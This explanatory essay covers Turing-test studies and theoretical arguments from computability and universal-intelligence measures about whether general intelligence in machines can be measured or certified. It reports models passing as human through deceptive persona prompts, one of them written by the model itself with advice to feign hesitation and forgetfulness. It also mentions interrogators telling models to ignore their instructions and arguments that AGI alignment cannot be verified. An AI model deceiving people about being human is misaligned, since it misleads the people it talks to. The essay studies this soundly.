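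Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. In 23 assessments, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those assessments were correct.

Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. That standard is easier to meet with few games. With only 36 verdicts, the margin of error is so wide that judges like these might be right 64% of the time and wrong only 28% of the time. The study also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether the judges could spot any machine. The model was instructed to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue and may have helped it.

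The Finnish study improved on the earlier ones in one respect. The researchers described the test to the model and asked it to write the persona prompt itself, so the result depends less on their skill at prompting. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out when asked. In its prompt, it recommended small hesitations, forgotten details and a little sarcasm, and warned against lists and constant friendly agreement.

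Judges with special knowledge might do better. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, however, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than others. Jones and Bergen recommend recruiting experts in AI or psychology, letting interrogators practise with feedback, and paying them for correct answers.

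### What the interrogators looked for

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style.

Intelligence can even be a disadvantage in the test. Interrogators tended to be right when they identified the person by something the person didn't know, and some judged ELIZA to be the person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The test is a poor measure of intelligence because it barely separates GPT-4.5 from ELIZA. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, although it can solve a vast range of problems that ELIZA cannot.

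The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the underlying model. In Messick's terms, much of the variation in scores is irrelevant to the construct if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but highly relevant if it is meant to measure the ability to seem human in a chat. Jones and Bergen think the test is best read as a measure of humanlikeness, specifically of how well a machine matches what the interrogator expects of people. They argue against the idea that the models won by simple tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That is a fair point about how difficult the test is, but seeming more human than someone does not require reasoning better than they do.

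### Block's table of conversations

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even if a machine passed a test with harder questions, this would not guarantee intelligence. In his thought experiment, people write down every possible conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies sound sensible. A machine stores them all. Each time the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass any one-hour test by looking up text, and the intelligence behind its replies would be that of the people who wrote them.

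Such a table would be impossibly large. Suppose that the interrogator types 100 words in all and has ten plausible choices for each one. The table needs an entry for every sequence:

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could hold one entry, the table would need 10²⁰ such universes to cover 100 words, which is only a few short messages.

Block's argument works even if nobody could build the machine. If intelligence is defined as the ability to pass the test, then anything conceivable that passes must be intelligent, so one conceivable exception refutes the definition. For the same reason, it refutes the claim that passing strictly guarantees intelligence. A pass can still be good evidence of intelligence, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though a smoke machine can also produce it.

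*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the lesson Block draws from the example. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, someone could deny that Block's machine is intelligent and still judge intelligence by behaviour.

### A pass as statistical evidence

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tries to reconcile two attitudes. Most philosophers think that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, yet if a machine really passed a full-scale test, refusing to call it intelligent would seem stubborn. Shieber's solution uses the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering questions that a bluffer would probably get wrong.

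For example, Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls that look identical to him are red and green. Ben hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference.

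A long conversation with unpredictable questions can work in a similar way against a stored table. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites a limit from cosmology of roughly 10¹²² bits of information in any process we could observe. Suppose that a table used all of that and needed only one bit per entry. With ten choices for each word, it could cover every conversation in which the interrogator types up to 122 words. If the interrogator types 140 words, the share of conversations it could cover is at most

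10¹²²/10¹⁴⁰ = 10⁻¹⁸

If every choice of word were equally likely, the lookup table would have a one in a billion billion chance of having a reply ready until the end of the test. A pass would not logically prove that the machine was doing something other than looking up replies, but it would leave negligible doubt.

Real interrogators are much more predictable than this. Many conversations begin with a greeting and a question about the other person's day, so a small table could get further than the calculation suggests. Passing is strong evidence only when the questions are hard to anticipate. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. Few interrogators did this, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway.

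Aaronson is interested in how the required resources grow as the test gets longer. Doubling the interrogator's 100 words to 200 squares the size of the lookup table, to 10²⁰⁰ entries. A program whose work grows with the square of the length would need to do only four times as much work. Several writers have argued that a compact and efficient program could pass only if it contained representations of concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, because otherwise we could not explain how so little code handles so many conversations. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but takes no position on whether efficiency is what separates a machine with a mind from one without.

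Human conversations have a limited length, so the table is finite and a computer could in principle follow it. Aaronson uses the table mainly to show that someone who thinks no computer could ever pass the Turing test has to argue that passing would take astronomical resources. He saw no compelling evidence for that in 2011, and the models that have since passed short tests are evidence against it.

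### What this rules out for a trained model

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table with one bit per entry and ten choices for each of the interrogator's words would need more storage than that by the thirteenth word. Llama therefore could not have passed 15-minute tests by looking up whole conversations.

A model that passes the test may still have drawn some of its replies from stored text or patterns instead of working them all out from scratch. Language models store a great deal of their training text, as the searches for memorised benchmark answers showed. They can also store patterns that apply to many conversations, such as how a teenager complains about homework or how someone dodges a personal question. A collection of such patterns can be compact, so the argument from size does not rule it out. Jones and Bergen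 note that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, and suggest that models can easily imitate writing about love or the wind on one's face because their training data contain so much of it.

Unlike Block's table, ELIZA is a small set of rules, yet it fooled interrogators in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games. It did not pass the test, but its results show that a compact program without much ability can sometimes be mistaken for a human in a short conversation.

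An interrogator could use new or altered problems, as benchmark testers do, to rule out answers that rely on stored patterns. Such problems are less useful in the Turing test than in an ordinary test, because a person may also refuse to answer or get them wrong. When Turing's imaginary interrogator asks for a sonnet, the reply is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." A model playing an introverted teenager can likewise turn down a maths problem and seem no less human. An examiner who wants to know whether the model can reason should mark its answers for correctness, without asking it to pass as human.

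### The 2026 comment in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (comment in *Nature*, February 2026) that current language models are already generally intelligent. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at UC San Diego. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

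Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. We can't observe another person's intelligence directly, so we infer it from what the person says and does. Chen and colleagues want us to judge models the same way. Harnad (1991) similarly observed in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice we all use some form of Turing test to decide who else has a mind.

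By general intelligence they mean breadth, or ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, together with depth, or strong performance within them. In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

1. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
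3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers. They don't think general intelligence can require the third, because hardly any people reach it. The Navier–Stokes proof is a reasonable candidate for that tier. Even in this argument for machine intelligence, passing the Turing test belongs to the lowest tier, and most of the support has to come from the second.

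One objection, in a published response to the comment, is that people and designed systems are not equivalent black boxes. When we talk to a stranger, we already know that the stranger has a human brain and learned to speak in roughly the way we did, and we have seen what other people who talk like that can do. We also know that companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and often on problems much like those in the second tier. That training could explain a model's good answer in ways that would be far-fetched for a person, who could not have read millions of solved problems.

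Chen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of system differ, but they deny that intelligence has to have a human form. They regard the brain as one possible design among others. Leon Bergen says openly that models learned about the world in ways unlike human learning, and that we lack a detailed account of how their abilities arose. According to Johnson, they also answer more specific objections:

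- Models sometimes invent facts, but people have false memories and biases, and we don't call them unintelligent for that.
- Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.
- Models can't do everything, but neither can any individual person.
- Models are not yet reliable or profitable enough for some employers, but those are commercial standards and not part of what intelligence means.

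Another objection is that models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Models have now solved many new problems in mathematics, which is evidence against this objection. They may still do so by recombining patterns, but then recombination can achieve much more than the objection assumes.

These answers convincingly rebut the view that a machine cannot be intelligent because it works differently from a brain. They are weaker against the black-box objection, which also concerns what we can infer from a given performance. If "generally intelligent" only means doing well on many kinds of demanding tasks, the second tier is direct evidence and the model's history hardly matters, as long as it had not seen the answers. But people who hear the term will also expect the model to do whatever a person with those results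 could do. That expectation depends on measurement invariance, for which there is little evidence, and it has already proved wrong for GPT-6 Astra, whose skill in mathematics did not carry over to Epoch AI's office work.

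## Arguments from computability about testing for general intelligence

Chen and colleagues disagree with their critics about how to weigh the evidence that a model is generally intelligent. Other researchers argue that no procedure could certify general intelligence in a machine, however much evidence people collect. Their arguments come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program could answer with unlimited time and memory.

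### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to nearly every property of what programs do.

Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others compute one that doesn't. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its function has the property. "Gives the right answer to every arithmetic word problem" is a non-trivial property. The theorem does not cover "has fewer than 1,000 lines", because two programs can compute the same function in different numbers of lines.

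The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose that someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it solves all arithmetic word problems. Take a program G that does solve them. To find out whether some other program M stops on an input w, we write a combined program that does the following with any word problem:

1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If M stops, it runs G on the word problem and gives G's answer.

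If M stops on w, the combined program solves every word problem, but more slowly than G. If M never stops, the combined program never reaches the second step and solves nothing. We could use the checker's verdict on the combined program to determine whether M stops on w. No program can determine this for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any non-trivial property that a program with no outputs lacks. If a program with no outputs has the property, we apply the construction to the opposite property.

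### Majumdar's argument about certification

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies the theorem to general intelligence. In Majumdar's definition, an agent is generally intelligent only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution (how much weight each task gets), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing, memory, time and other resources. The agent must then meet nine conditions. The condition for breadth is

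P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the score that counts as competent and δ is the share of tasks on which the agent may fall short. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.8 on 95% of the tasks, counted by weight. Other conditions require the agent to learn new tasks from limited experience, to benefit from practice on other tasks, to combine its skills and to judge accurately how likely it is to succeed.

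These conditions concern an agent's behavior, and only some agents meet them. Majumdar therefore concludes from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can approve all the agents that meet them and no others. An agent cannot run such a procedure on itself either, so Majumdar also rejects any plan in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself and certifies each new version as generally intelligent.

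In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita published a related argument about safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every sufficiently powerful system, whether the system is safe or whether it will remain safe after rewriting its own code.

### Every program and one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. As Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, it does not rule out settling the question for one program. For example, a program whose only instruction is "return 0" clearly stops. A checker can also avoid mistakes by answering "don't know" whenever it cannot analyse a program. The theorem implies only that such a checker will fail to identify some programs that have the property. An evaluator usually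 wants to know about one or a few models, so does not need a method that works on every possible program.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check whether one fixed, finite configuration is safe, but argues that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. That does not follow. Suppose that a program prints a number, that each update adds 2 to the number, and that 10 is the only unsafe output. A program that prints 8 now will be unsafe after its next update, but one that prints 1 now will only ever print odd numbers. We can therefore prove that it will never print 10, even though every update changes its output.

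*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys such theorems and concludes that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. It also finds that some of the theorems rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

### Fixed limits and success rates

Real tests limit how much a model can read and how long it can run. Suppose an evaluator allows prompts of up to 1,000 tokens and stops every answer after an hour. Then there are finitely many prompts, and every run ends. In principle, the evaluator could learn everything the model does within those limits by running it on every prompt.

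Testing a model on every possible prompt is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point with chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10⁴⁴) but far too many for anyone to check. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

An evaluator who wants a success rate can avoid most of that work by sampling. A random sample of 500 problems gives an estimate with a margin of error, even if no algorithm could decide how the model behaves on every input. The estimate has a small chance of being badly wrong, but an evaluator can claim "about 90% on similar problems" without the certificate that Majumdar considers, which must never be wrong.

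### Whether Rice's theorem applies to agents with a budget

Majumdar's definition includes a resource budget, which undermines the use of Rice's theorem. The combined program in the proof has to run M first, and M may take any amount of time. An agent with a one-hour budget cannot wait longer than that, so the checker's verdict on it would show at most whether M halts within an hour, which anyone can find out by running M for an hour. The checker would therefore not solve the halting problem, and the proof would not reach a contradiction.

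Rice's theorem applies to a collection of programs that includes at least one for every computable function. Majumdar shows that every agent within the budget computes some computable function. The proof requires the converse, that for every computable function, some agent within the budget computes it, but a fixed budget makes this impossible.

If each run has a limited budget, a computer could in principle calculate an agent's weighted average score to any desired precision, even for an infinite list of tasks. It would have to be able to compute each task's weight and score each run. For example, it could run the agent on task after task until the tasks tried made up 99.9% of the total weight. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the remaining tasks could change the average by at most 0.001.

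The problem can become undecidable again if the time limit grows with the task number and the agent must get every task right. Suppose an agent, on task number n, runs a program M for n steps and then answers correctly unless M has stopped. Each task takes a limited time, but the agent gets every task right only if M never stops. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every agent of this kind, whether it ever fails. Majumdar's conclusion may be true for some definitions of general intelligence, but it needs a different proof.

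Fox had already questioned such uses of Rice's theorem, in reply to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. Fox argues that the theorem is about the functions machines compute, so it applies to a trait of machines only if all machines that compute the same function share it. Speed is not such a trait, because adding useless loops to a fast program makes it slow without changing its outputs. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people might not have called it intelligent, however good the replies were. If intelligence does depend on speed, two machines could give identical answers while only one was intelligent, and Rice's theorem would not apply to intelligence.

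Fox acknowledges that the link between speed and intelligence is only a conjecture. Fox also proves that a trait outside the theorem can still be undecidable. For example, "has an even number of lines and stops on every input" is outside the theorem because it depends on the program's text. We can add a blank line to any program with an odd number of lines, so we could use a checker for this trait to decide whether any program stops on every input, which no algorithm can do. Fox concludes that nobody has shown whether an algorithm could recognise intelligence in an arbitrary machine, and that the answer depends on a more exact definition of intelligence.

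### How a small change in the tasks affects a result

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make an agent stop qualifying as generally intelligent. Majumdar measures the change by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an evaluator replaces 1% of the tasks, the distance is at most 0.01.

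For scores between 0 and 1, a change of distance d has a limited effect on the average:

|new average − old average| ≤ d

Moving a share d of the weight to other tasks changes the average score by at most d, because the score on that share can change by at most 1. Replacing 1% of the tasks therefore changes the average by at most one percentage point.

A pass is less stable than an average score, because a small change to the tasks can reverse it. Suppose the pass mark is an average of 90% and a model averages 90.5%. If the evaluator replaces 1% of the tasks, all of which the model solves, with tasks it fails, its average falls to 89.5% and it no longer passes.

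Majumdar's proof establishes less than the claim. It adds a task that the agent fails and gives it a weight greater than δ, the share of failures allowed. If δ is 10%, the change in the distribution can be more than 10%, which is not arbitrarily small. An agent that fails a share f of the tasks can lose its pass only if the change is larger than δ − f. With 10% allowed, an agent that fails 2% of the tasks will still pass after any change of up to 8%, while one that fails 9.9% is certain to pass only if the change is at most 0.1%. An arbitrarily small change is enough only when the agent already fails exactly the allowed share. Majumdar's proof about robustness has a similar gap. The condition allows the agent's score to drop on a certain share of tasks, but the proof treats any drop as a violation.

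A developer who announces that a model "passed" should therefore also publish its score and the pass mark, so that readers can see how easily the verdict could change. An average with a list of the tasks is more informative, but switching from word problems to invoices replaces all the tasks, so d is 1 and the inequality gives no information. Even replacing 1% of the tasks can add $10,000 to the expected cost of each task if one failure can cost $1 million.

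Majumdar is right that a claim of generality has to specify the tasks, their weights and the budget. An agent that did well under every possible weighting would have to do well on every task, because one weighting puts all the weight on the agent's worst task. No person could meet that standard. Majumdar also argues that a forecast of when AGI will arrive has no formal meaning unless it specifies these things. Forecasters can answer this by naming the tasks.

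### The Legg–Hutter measure

One way to avoid choosing the tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is any world that a program could simulate, in which the agent acts and receives observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, up to a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

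Each additional bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Noughts and crosses would count for far more than a realistic simulation of a hospital. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting as a way to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Unlike Chollet's definition, Legg and Hutter's formula does not reduce the score for prior knowledge.

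Nobody can compute the measure, partly because it is an infinite sum and partly because no program can calculate K. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first text whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. That would be a contradiction, because the short program would itself be a program for the text and would be far shorter than a million bits. People can find a short program for an environment, but they have no general way to confirm that it is the shortest.

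The measure also depends on the programming language, or reference machine, we use to write the programs. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But if the constant is 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

AIXI is a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the measure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, if by far the shortest program in a language produces a world that rewards agents for always pressing the left button, an agent that does nothing else would get a nearly perfect score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore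 includes the chosen weighting in the definition. Including every environment still requires choosing a task distribution, because the choice of language determines how much each environment counts.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their longer paper on the measure, Legg and Hutter write that a definition of intelligence should ideally also work as a practical test. They suggest running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with something computable, such as Levin complexity, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. An earlier test of this kind, the C-Test, used Levin complexity to set the difficulty of sequence puzzles like those in IQ tests. Legg and Hutter describe the results from people who took it as intuitively reasonable.

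A finite version of the measure would give an agent's average reward in the chosen environments, with the chosen weights and time limits. If the evaluator sampled the environments at random, the average would have a margin of error like any benchmark score. A high average would not establish that the agent does well in the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of self-driving cars. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts without the knowledge of our roads that engineers build into an ordinary self-driving system. Passengers have no reason to care that the ordinary system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

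### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard's *On the Measure of a Model* (November 2025) proposes that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. It starts from a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which doesn't require assuming that a hidden trait produces the scores. The paper also reports that models' results on the ARC puzzles did not match their ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

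Of two models with the same average, one may fail only the hardest tasks while the other fails some easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot the success rate ψ(h) against the difficulty h and calculate how widely the successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by the success rate. They define generality as 1/S, so a model is more general when its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and then stop at a clear limit.

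This works only for models of similar overall ability. If a model solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing harder, S² equals H³/12. A model with a limit of 2 then has a generality of about 1.22, and one with a limit of 10 has a generality of about 0.11. The stronger model solves everything the weaker one does and much more, but its generality is about a tenth as high. Evaluators would have to report a model's ability alongside its generality.

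Dhar and colleagues also overstate the precision that comes from testing many tasks. They claim that with n tasks and m questions per task, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But an earlier inequality in their proof includes a term proportional to 1/√n, which more questions per task cannot reduce. With 100 tasks and 10,000 questions in each, 1/√(nm) is 0.001 and 1/√n is 0.1. As in Milletarì and Kundu's formula for repeated attempts, the error due to differences between tasks shrinks only when the evaluator adds more tasks.

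The basic proposal is still sensible, because a model's good performance across a stated range of tasks supports a claim about that range, whether or not intelligence is a single real trait. But someone has to choose the range, the weights and, for the second measure, a scale of difficulty.

### Turing-complete architectures

A system is Turing-complete if, with enough memory and the right program, it can compute anything that any computer can. Gumbau Mezquita treats Turing-completeness, together with open-ended self-modification, as a mark of general intelligence. But a neural network with a Turing-complete architecture is not necessarily generally capable.

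An ordinary laptop is a counterexample to that argument. Apart from its limited memory, it is Turing-complete, but it cannot play chess until someone installs a chess program. Fox likewise expects people to object if anyone calls an ordinary Linux computer intelligent. A proof that an architecture is Turing-complete establishes that, for each computable function, some setting of the parameters makes a network with that architecture compute it, given enough memory and time. The proof gives no reason to think that training has found a useful setting. Two networks with the same architecture can have completely different abilities, and a network with random parameters has almost none.

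A language model with access to a computer has a similar kind of universality, because it can write and run programs. But it still has to come up with the right program, and evaluators have to test whether it can do so for a given range of tasks.

### Undecidability and human-level machines

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that machines can never match human mathematicians. They relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. They held that people can see that these statements are true, while a machine that follows the system cannot prove them. A common objection is that people can't be sure such a statement is true unless they are certain that their own reasoning is consistent, and they can't be certain of that.

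The halting problem limits people too, unless they can do something that no computer can. Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything that a physical process can. If that is right and human thought is a physical process, no person could solve the halting problem for every program. The thesis is not a theorem, so someone could reject it, but they would need a reason to think that brains can compute something a Turing machine can't, and the existence of undecidable problems doesn't provide one.

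Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a narrower result with strict definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

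Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always answers when asked whether a program stops. They write a program that asks A whether the program itself stops. The program loops for ever if A answers that it stops, and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

If A answered "it stops", the answer would be false. If A is safe, it therefore gives another answer, and the program stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can follow this proof and conclude that the program stops, but A cannot say so without making it false. So people can solve a problem that A cannot, which means A is not an AGI under the definition. Engineers could build a new version of A that solves this problem, but the same method would produce another program that the new version could not handle.

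The result does not show that people are superior to machines in general. We could write a program that asks a mathematician, Priya, whether the program will stop, then loops for ever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Priya never makes false claims, other people or an AI system could work out that the program will stop, but she cannot truthfully say so. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from Lucas and Penrose's argument, and say they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning.

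Time limits do not completely remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also construct a program that calls A to determine whether the program itself will run for more than T steps. The program stops immediately if A answers yes and otherwise loops forever. If A answered yes well before step T, the program would stop too early and A would be wrong. A safe system therefore has to take almost T steps or answer "don't know", while people who trust it know straight away that the program runs for more than T steps. An evaluator can still check behaviour within a fixed limit by running the program, but for some programs a safe system cannot determine that behaviour much faster.

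The definition of AGI is so demanding that a single contrived program is enough to disqualify a system that solves every other problem better than people do. The definition of safety is also demanding. Today's language models don't meet it because they sometimes make false claims, so the main theorem sets no limit on what they can do. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, as long as any probability they give is within 0.25 of the true value.
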